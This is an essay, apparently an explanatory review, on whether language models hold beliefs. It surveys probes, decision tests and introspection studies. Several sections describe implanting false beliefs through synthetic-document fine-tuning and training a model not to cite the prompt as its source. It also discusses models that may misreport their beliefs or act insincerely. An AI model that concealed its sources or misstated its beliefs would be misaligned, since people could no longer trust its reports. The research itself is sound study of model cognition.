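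Another approach is to tell the model what each outcome is worth. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) first asks the model for a probability without mentioning any action or payoff, and averages five answers. It then presents the same decision in several forms. For example, insurance might cost 100 and pay 400 if a flood occurs, and a bet on a flood might risk 100 to win 300. Both are worth taking only if the chance of a flood is above 25%. If a model puts the chance at 40% and buys the insurance but refuses the bet, it has not acted consistently on its stated probability and the payoffs.

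A language model's choices might reflect a dislike of gambling, which many people share. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers tell models what to value, but it cites a second study by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences. A model whose choice does not match its stated probability may therefore be misreporting its belief or ignoring the payoffs.

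### Whether models have stable dispositions to act

A single choice can have almost any cause, but a belief should affect many choices. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. On their version of interpretationism, a system's beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote its goals. A model that behaved in too disorganised a way to have goals would therefore have no beliefs, however much information its network contained.

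They think a model can have goals even if it produces only text. Some models control robot arms. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can pick out a bag of crisps from a counter when asked. More importantly, a person who spent her whole life typing could still have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein's early evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that an earlier ChatGPT model tended to make higher offers if it had already played as the responder. GPT-4's offers did not change, but it tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already played as the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can take other players into account when they plan. The results could also reflect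 training on a great deal of text about fairness, and the two models adjusted in different ways.

Assistants that write software give stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and try again when something fails. It is natural to explain this by saying that the assistant wants the program to work and believes that the fault is in a particular file. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications:

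- The user sets the assistant's goals.
- Each session starts afresh, so beliefs do not build up from one to the next.
- Training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt, as the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued.

The first two matter less for belief than for other aspects of having a mind. An employee who follows instructions still has beliefs about how to carry them out, and knowing the instructions makes those beliefs easier to infer. A man who forgot everything overnight would still have beliefs during the day. The third is more serious. If the assistant looked for the fault in one file when the user said "fix" and in another when he said "repair", there would be little reason to say it believed the fault was in either.

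Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the greatest threat to the claim that models have beliefs. One reply, similar to Chalmers's appeal to threads, is that every session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different users because it does not always say what it believes. Almost any answer pleases someone, so to test the second reply, researchers would have to say in advance what would please a given user and then check whether the model says it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is "genuinely open" and call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is across prompts.

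Bryan Wilder, one of the researchers on the diagnosis study, is more willing to speak of beliefs. He relies on a test like Dennett's, which a system passes if attributing beliefs to it helps to predict its behaviour, and he thinks strong models come close enough to passing in simple decision tasks. He adds that an interpreter needs some standard of what a rational agent would believe, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs could explain any behaviour. He recommends "What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide", by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, for a fuller account of how such ideas apply to models. Wilder leaves open whether the believer is the network, the network with a particular set of instructions, or the network with a whole conversation.

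### A file that is safe to delete

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear some space on a computer. It says that an old data file is safe to delete, then copies the file to another disk and deletes the original. The copy seems to tell against the statement, but there are at least four ways to explain it:

- **Insincerity.** The assistant believes that someone needs the file, but says otherwise because the user is impatient to have it gone.
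- **Low confidence.** It believes that the file is probably not needed, but is not sure.
- **Trained caution.** Its training has given it a routine of copying every file before deleting it, whatever it believes about the file.
- **A different use of "safe".** By "safe to delete" it means that nothing will be lost for good, and the copy is what makes this true.

What the assistant says really conflicts with what it believes only if it is insincere. An assistant that is confident nobody needs a file may still have good reason to copy it. If copying takes one minute and losing a needed file would mean eight hours (480 minutes) of extra work for the user, a copy is worth making whenever the chance that the file is needed is above 1 in 480, or about 0.2%. An assistant that is 99% sure nobody needs the file should therefore still copy it, just as a woman who is sure her house will not burn down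 this year may still insure it.

Further observations can help to separate the explanations. The table gives one for each pair.

| Explanations | Change to the situation | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity or low confidence | The user says that he would welcome a warning | An insincere assistant now says that the file is needed; an unsure one says that it probably is not |
| Insincerity or trained caution | The file is an empty one that the assistant has just created by mistake | Only an assistant with the routine makes a copy |
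| Insincerity or a different use of "safe" | Copying is impossible, and the user asks again whether the file is safe to delete | An insincere assistant still says yes; one that means "recoverable" says no |
| Low confidence or trained caution | A search shows that no person or program uses the file | An unsure assistant stops making copies; one with the routine continues |
| Low confidence or a different use of "safe" | The user asks about a file that is clearly needed but already has a copy | An unsure assistant says that it is not safe to delete; one that means "recoverable" says that it is |
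| Trained caution or a different use of "safe" | A tested copy of the old data file already exists | An assistant with the routine makes another; one that means "recoverable" does not |

Some of these observations are of what the assistant says and others are of what it does, and each depends on assumptions. The user's offer to welcome a warning is informative only if the assistant believes him, and the search is informative only if the assistant trusts the results. More than one explanation may also be true. For example, an assistant that routinely makes copies may also be unsure about this file.

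How long the assistant is willing to spend making a copy can give a rough measure of its confidence. A copy that took an hour would be worth making only if the chance that the file is needed were above 60/480, or 12.5%. An assistant that makes the copy when it takes a minute but not when it takes an hour behaves as though it puts the chance between 0.2% and 12.5%. This is Ramsey's method again, and it depends on the assistant caring about the user's time as much as assumed here.

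If each conversation has its own beliefs, a researcher who tried these changes in new conversations might be studying different agents. She can instead save the original conversation just before the assistant says that the file is safe, restore the computer to the same state, and rerun the conversation many times with one detail changed. Nobody can do this with a person, who would remember the first attempt.

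## Whether a model's internal states or self-reports can settle what it believes

Someone who can save and rerun a conversation with a language model can also record every number the network computed. If some pattern in those numbers marked a sentence as true, a researcher could apparently read the model's belief from the pattern, without working out what the model was trying to achieve or what it meant by its words. The symmetry argument would then hold for people but not for language models.

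### Training a probe for truth

A network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, and changes the list at each layer. At every layer, a token's list can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. So if the network computes whether "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true, the result should be somewhere in the activations for the last word. A probe is a separate, much smaller classifier that takes these activations, but not the sentence, as input and returns a number between 0 and 1.

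Suppose that there were only two activations, *x* and *y*. A simple probe would calculate

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ax* + *by* + *c*)),

and training would adjust *a*, *b* and *c* until *p* was close to 1 for statements that a person had labelled true and close to 0 for the rest. If training settled on *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = 0, a statement with activations of 2 and 1 would get a score of about 0.73, and one with activations of 1 and 3 would get about 0.12. Real probes do much the same with thousands of activations.

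Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used this method in 2023 on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check whether it had learned something about truth in general.

Labeling the sentences still requires interpretation. To label "Tripoli is a city in Libya" as true, a person must know what it means. The label helps to locate the model's beliefs only if the sentence means the same to the model and the model is usually right about such things. The visitor to Hungary made a similar assumption when she supposed that the shopkeeper was usually right about the weather, but she could at least see him nod, whereas the researcher has only a sentence that the model has processed and her own opinion of whether it is true.

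If a model used "yawl" for the boats that other speakers call ketches, the labels would be wrong about some of its beliefs. One unusual word would matter little among thousands of statements, and a model trained on English text probably uses most words as English writers do. That assumption is reasonable, but it applies the principle of charity again.

### What the early probes learned

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. At first the probes did well, with accuracies between 69% and 97% depending on the subject and the layer. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate. The table gives the range of accuracies across three layers.

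| Statements tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts without negation | 81–83% |
| Negated facts, with no negated datasets in training | 37–41% |
| Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

A probe that had detected the model's view of what is true should have correctly classified statements containing "doesn't" without further training. These probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann compare them to a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by detecting grass.

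Later work by Bürger and colleagues may explain the failure. They report that models track truth along two directions in their activations, one of which depends on whether the statement is negated. Suppose that one activation is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Another is +1 for true statements without "not" and for false statements with it, and −1 for all others. The two activations always match for statements without "not", so training a probe only on those statements doesn't determine which activation it will use. If it relies on the second, it will get every negated statement wrong.

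More varied training statements can fix this fault. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that people can label only what they are sure of, which excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or a prediction about the minimum wage. Nearly all settled truths are also widely believed and found in textbooks, so a probe might learn to recognise either of those properties instead of truth. If some labels are wrong, it may even score better that way, because it is trained to predict the labels. These properties are most likely to differ from truth on questions where nobody knows the answer, which is where researchers most want to use probes.

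Even a probe that predicted truth perfectly might not measure what the model believes. In Levinstein and Herrmann's analogy, a man forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they are not what his uncle believes, since the uncle buys shares according to his own mistaken predictions.

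### Training a probe without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They gave a model pairs of statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities that added up to 1. If the probabilities are *p* and *q*, the probe tries to minimise

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The second term stops the probe from satisfying the first by outputting 0.5 every time, but it also pushes every output towards certainty. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001, however unsure the model is. The probe's probabilities therefore don't measure how confident the model is.

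A probe can also get a very low total by giving 1 to statements that contain "not" and 0 to those that don't, or the reverse. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the probes still did it on Levinstein and Herrmann's statements. Exchanging *p* and *q* also leaves the total unchanged, so a probe that gave high scores to everything the model took to be false would do just as well as one that gave them to everything it took to be true. A researcher must check the probe against at least a few statements whose truth-values she knows to find out which kind she has.

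Probes have improved since 2023. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite work suggesting that many difficulties with negation can be overcome. They also mention Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's finding that, in large enough models, activations separate true statements from false ones along a straight line, and that altering the activations changes whether the model treats a statement as true. But they find no consensus that models have beliefs.

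### Four requirements for a belief-like state

What would a state inside a model have to do to count as a belief? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state mostly marks true statements as true, on matters where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives the same verdict when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
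- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities can also read the model's beliefs about plants.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way that a believer relies on a belief, to work out what to produce.

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern that is strong when a model processes true statements about capital cities and weak when it processes false ones. The pattern also handles "not" and "and" correctly, so it is accurate and coherent within this subject. It does not track truth in chemistry, so it fails uniformity. She then alters the pattern so that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" registers as false, and asks the model for directions to the Australian parliament. If the model still sends her to Canberra, the pattern also fails the requirement of use. It contains information about capitals, as the uncle's advice contains information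 about shares, but the model's behaviour does not depend on it.

Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and then pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the intervention has succeeded, and the model was probably using that representation.

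Herrmann and Levinstein admit that use is hard to test in general. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two will behave very differently. A researcher therefore needs some idea of the model's aim to say whether a state has affected its output in the way a belief should, just as she would need some idea of a person's aims to interpret their conduct. Herrmann and Levinstein also connect accuracy with Davidson's principle of charity, and acknowledge that they require uniformity partly because it makes a state useful to researchers. A model that tracked truth in a different way for every subject might still have beliefs, but nobody would know where to look for them.

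### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that a state could meet all these requirements and still not be a belief. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A shooting instructor who has just emptied a revolver may still handle it as though it were loaded. This acceptance guides her actions, fits with much else she does and applies to many kinds of gun, but if asked to bet, she would bet that the chamber was empty.

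Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas what people accept changes with what is at stake. Observers therefore tell belief from acceptance by changing the evidence and the stakes and watching what a person does. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to make this distinction. Probes also can't easily reveal fragmented beliefs, which would guide a model in some contexts but not in others. Friedman and Duede compare researchers who study only a model's components to someone trying to discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. A biologist who has seen birds fly knows what to look for in a feather. Similarly, they think a researcher needs to observe a model in many situations before she can say what its internal states are for.

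Much of their own programme does not depend on models having beliefs. They describe experiments by Jiayi Geng and colleagues in which models answered questions about, for example, banning single-use plastics, and then chose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models read or argued about the subject, both their answers and their choices shifted. Users can learn something from this about when an assistant is likely to change its advice, even if the assistant has no beliefs.

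The best reply is that researchers can use both behaviour and activations. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend examining internal states because we can learn so little about models from their behaviour. A researcher could vary the evidence and the stakes, as Friedman and Duede advise, and read the internal state each time. If the state stayed the same when only the stakes changed, that would suggest belief. This method would be most useful where a model had learned to behave identically whatever it believed.

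People had to check the first thermometers against things whose temperature they could already judge roughly, such as ice and boiling water. After that, a thermometer could show that someone was wrong about how warm a room was. Similarly, a probe that matched a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations might be good evidence when the behaviour was misleading. But Friedman and Duede would still be right, as the requirement of use already implies, that the probe's readings get their meaning from behaviour, because the researcher first checked it against behaviour.

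### Beliefs that researchers planted

Probes, statements and wider behaviour are hard to check against each other because nobody knows independently what a model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to knowing by trying to implant false beliefs in models. They used Llama 3.3 70B in most of their experiments. Some of the 24 false claims were plausible ones about recent events, such as a golfer rejecting a move to another tour. Others were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

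The researchers compared three ways of implanting a falsehood in a model. The first was to state it persuasively in the prompt, and the second was to edit the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact. The third, which they call synthetic document fine-tuning, was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents written as if the falsehood were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one case, the documents implied that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

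A model that merely repeated the figure of 450°F might have learned only a sentence. So the researchers asked for software for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. They also challenged the models, either by telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue with it over four turns. Editing the network did badly throughout. The table summarises the other results and shows two of the four kinds of falsehood for the invented documents.

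| How the researchers implanted the falsehood | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge | Read as true by an ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually, unless blatant | Often abandoned | Usually, unless blatant |
| Invented documents, plausible recent event | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Invented documents, blatant falsehood | Less often | Often abandoned | Less often |

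For plausible falsehoods in the invented documents, the different kinds of evidence were mostly consistent. A model that stated a falsehood also used it in its work, defended it in argument and represented it much as it represented true statements. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rarely gave up an implanted claim even when the researchers prompted it to think for longer and look for contradictions.

Persuasive prompts give a stronger reason to doubt probes. The ordinary probes usually classified the prompted falsehoods as true, but the models often abandoned those falsehoods when challenged. Slocum and colleagues had trained these probes on 200 multiple-choice statements and confirmed that they worked on other sets of simple claims, so the probes were less fragile than those of 2023. Perhaps they detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation, which is closer to acceptance than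 to belief.

The researchers then tried a stricter kind of probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 true claims they had not implanted, and looked for any pattern that separated the true claims from the false ones. They tested each probe on subjects left out of its training. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then.

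The model may still believe a falsehood that the probe detects in this way. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of their style. Similarly, a person's memory of a fact she read in a tabloid might differ detectably from her other memories even if she believed it just as firmly.

The model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity is the hardest to describe. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as false. The researchers could not tell from what they had implanted which of these responses showed its belief. The model might have accepted the law for solving problems, or its beliefs might be fragmented. Or it might, like Schwitzgebel's Juliet, be in between believing the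 law and not believing it, in which case there would be no further fact for a better probe to find.

### Training a model not to mention its source

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build a single model that would believe whatever they put in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on invented documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the relevant fact in the tag, and then tested it on new false facts. One was that New York is in the Himalayas and is the capital of Canada. To see whether a model had taken this in, they could ask roughly how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

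A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B model did this 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. The model was still less able to hold its position when a user pushed back than one trained on a single fact.

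A further stage of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the rates again but made them harder to trust, because the training might have made the model believe the fact more deeply, or only taught it not to say "the provided facts state that".

The researchers therefore also examined the models' internal activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they are associated with. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", which were prominent when the original model processed answers based on a false fact in the tag. When the specially trained model processed such answers, these words were no more prominent than when it recalled true facts.

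This supports the view that the model did not privately regard the facts as false, and the model's answers alone could not have provided this evidence. But it assumes, as the researchers state, that a model repeating something it takes to be false will tend to show internal signs of scepticism. A model that had stopped assessing the fact might show none. For claims about the model's own situation, such as whether anyone was testing it, Sutradhar and Roger measured only behaviour, and they do not say that the model believed those claims.

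### Whether a model can beat an outside observer

If models had something like first-person authority, researchers could ask them about their beliefs and give the answers special weight. Davidson based human authority on the fact that listeners have to interpret a speaker, who does not have to interpret herself. Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that asking a model would help. They thought it would probably give whatever answer its training had made reasonable, without examining its internal state.

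Experiments on this question test, in different ways, whether a model's report about itself is more accurate than what an outside observer could infer from the same evidence. For example, a model could correctly report that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers without introspecting if its training included many corrections of its answers, since anyone who had seen those corrections could reach the same conclusion.

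Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a second model as the observer. They asked the first model what it would do in a hypothetical situation, such as what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to complete a certain sentence. They then gave it the sentence itself to check its prediction. The model could not write out its reasoning before predicting, so it could not write the answer first and read the character from it.

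Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until the researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of it. On new sets of questions, this training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test for introspection, the researchers trained both Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. Although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model, it predicted Llama's behaviour 17 percentage points less accurately than Llama did.

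Binder and colleagues suggest that Llama may have partly worked out its answer internally and then reported a feature of it. But models could not predict features of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help them with related tasks that required self-knowledge.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides which of them is the model being predicted. A woman may predict what she will order in a restaurant better than a stranger can. But if the identical twin she grew up with predicts it just as well, her success may come from tastes they share rather than from introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore compared models with close relatives, including copies that differed only in the random numbers from which training began.

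Researchers tested 21 models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's preference between two sentences as the difference between the log probabilities it gave them. If it gives "The cats sleep" four times the probability of "The cats sleeps", the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. They also asked each model in words which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model.

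Song and colleagues found no evidence that language models have privileged access to their own probabilities. Models scored well on grammar both when asked directly and when measured by their probabilities, but the two methods agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. How well one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, with no extra advantage when they were the same model. A second experiment, on predicting words, also produced no evidence of privileged access.

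This weakens the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but it does not refute every result in *Looking Inward*. Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour by training it further, without telling it about the change. The model then predicted its new behaviour rather than its old, even in situations that the further training had not covered. The old and new versions were closely related, so general similarity is a less convincing explanation here. Song and colleagues did not train their models to describe themselves, and their test could detect introspection only about how two very similar models differ. Models may have little self-access by default but be able to acquire some with training.

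In 2025, Anthropic researchers studying introspective awareness tested this more directly by inserting the activation pattern for a concept into a model as it ran and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Some Claude models could sometimes detect and name the concept, though not reliably. An observer who saw only the conversation before the model replied could not have guessed the concept, so a correct report gave information that observer lacked. However, an observer with a good probe could have read the concept from the same activations. Whether a model has privileged access therefore depends on which evidence the observer is allowed to use, and researchers can see far more of a model than anyone can see of another person.

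None of these experiments asked directly about belief, and a speaker may not need this kind of introspection to have authority about what it believes. The woman can say whether she believes the gun is loaded by thinking about the gun. Similarly, a model asked whether it believes that cakes bake at 450°F could answer by considering cakes, and a near-identical model would give the same answer without access to the first model's states. The first model's report would be good evidence of its belief as long as the process that produced the report also guided the rest of its behaviour. With grammar, models' answers only weakly match their probabilities, which suggests that the process that produces a model's answers can differ from the one that guides its other behaviour.

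The model trained on inverse-cube gravity would suit a harder test. A researcher could ask it in advance whether it would use the false law in a physics problem and whether it would reject the law in someone else's essay. An observer who had read the invented documents would probably expect it to treat the law the same way in both cases. If the model correctly predicted that it would use the law in the problem but reject it in the essay, it would know something about itself that the observer could not learn from the documents or from a single plain statement of its belief.
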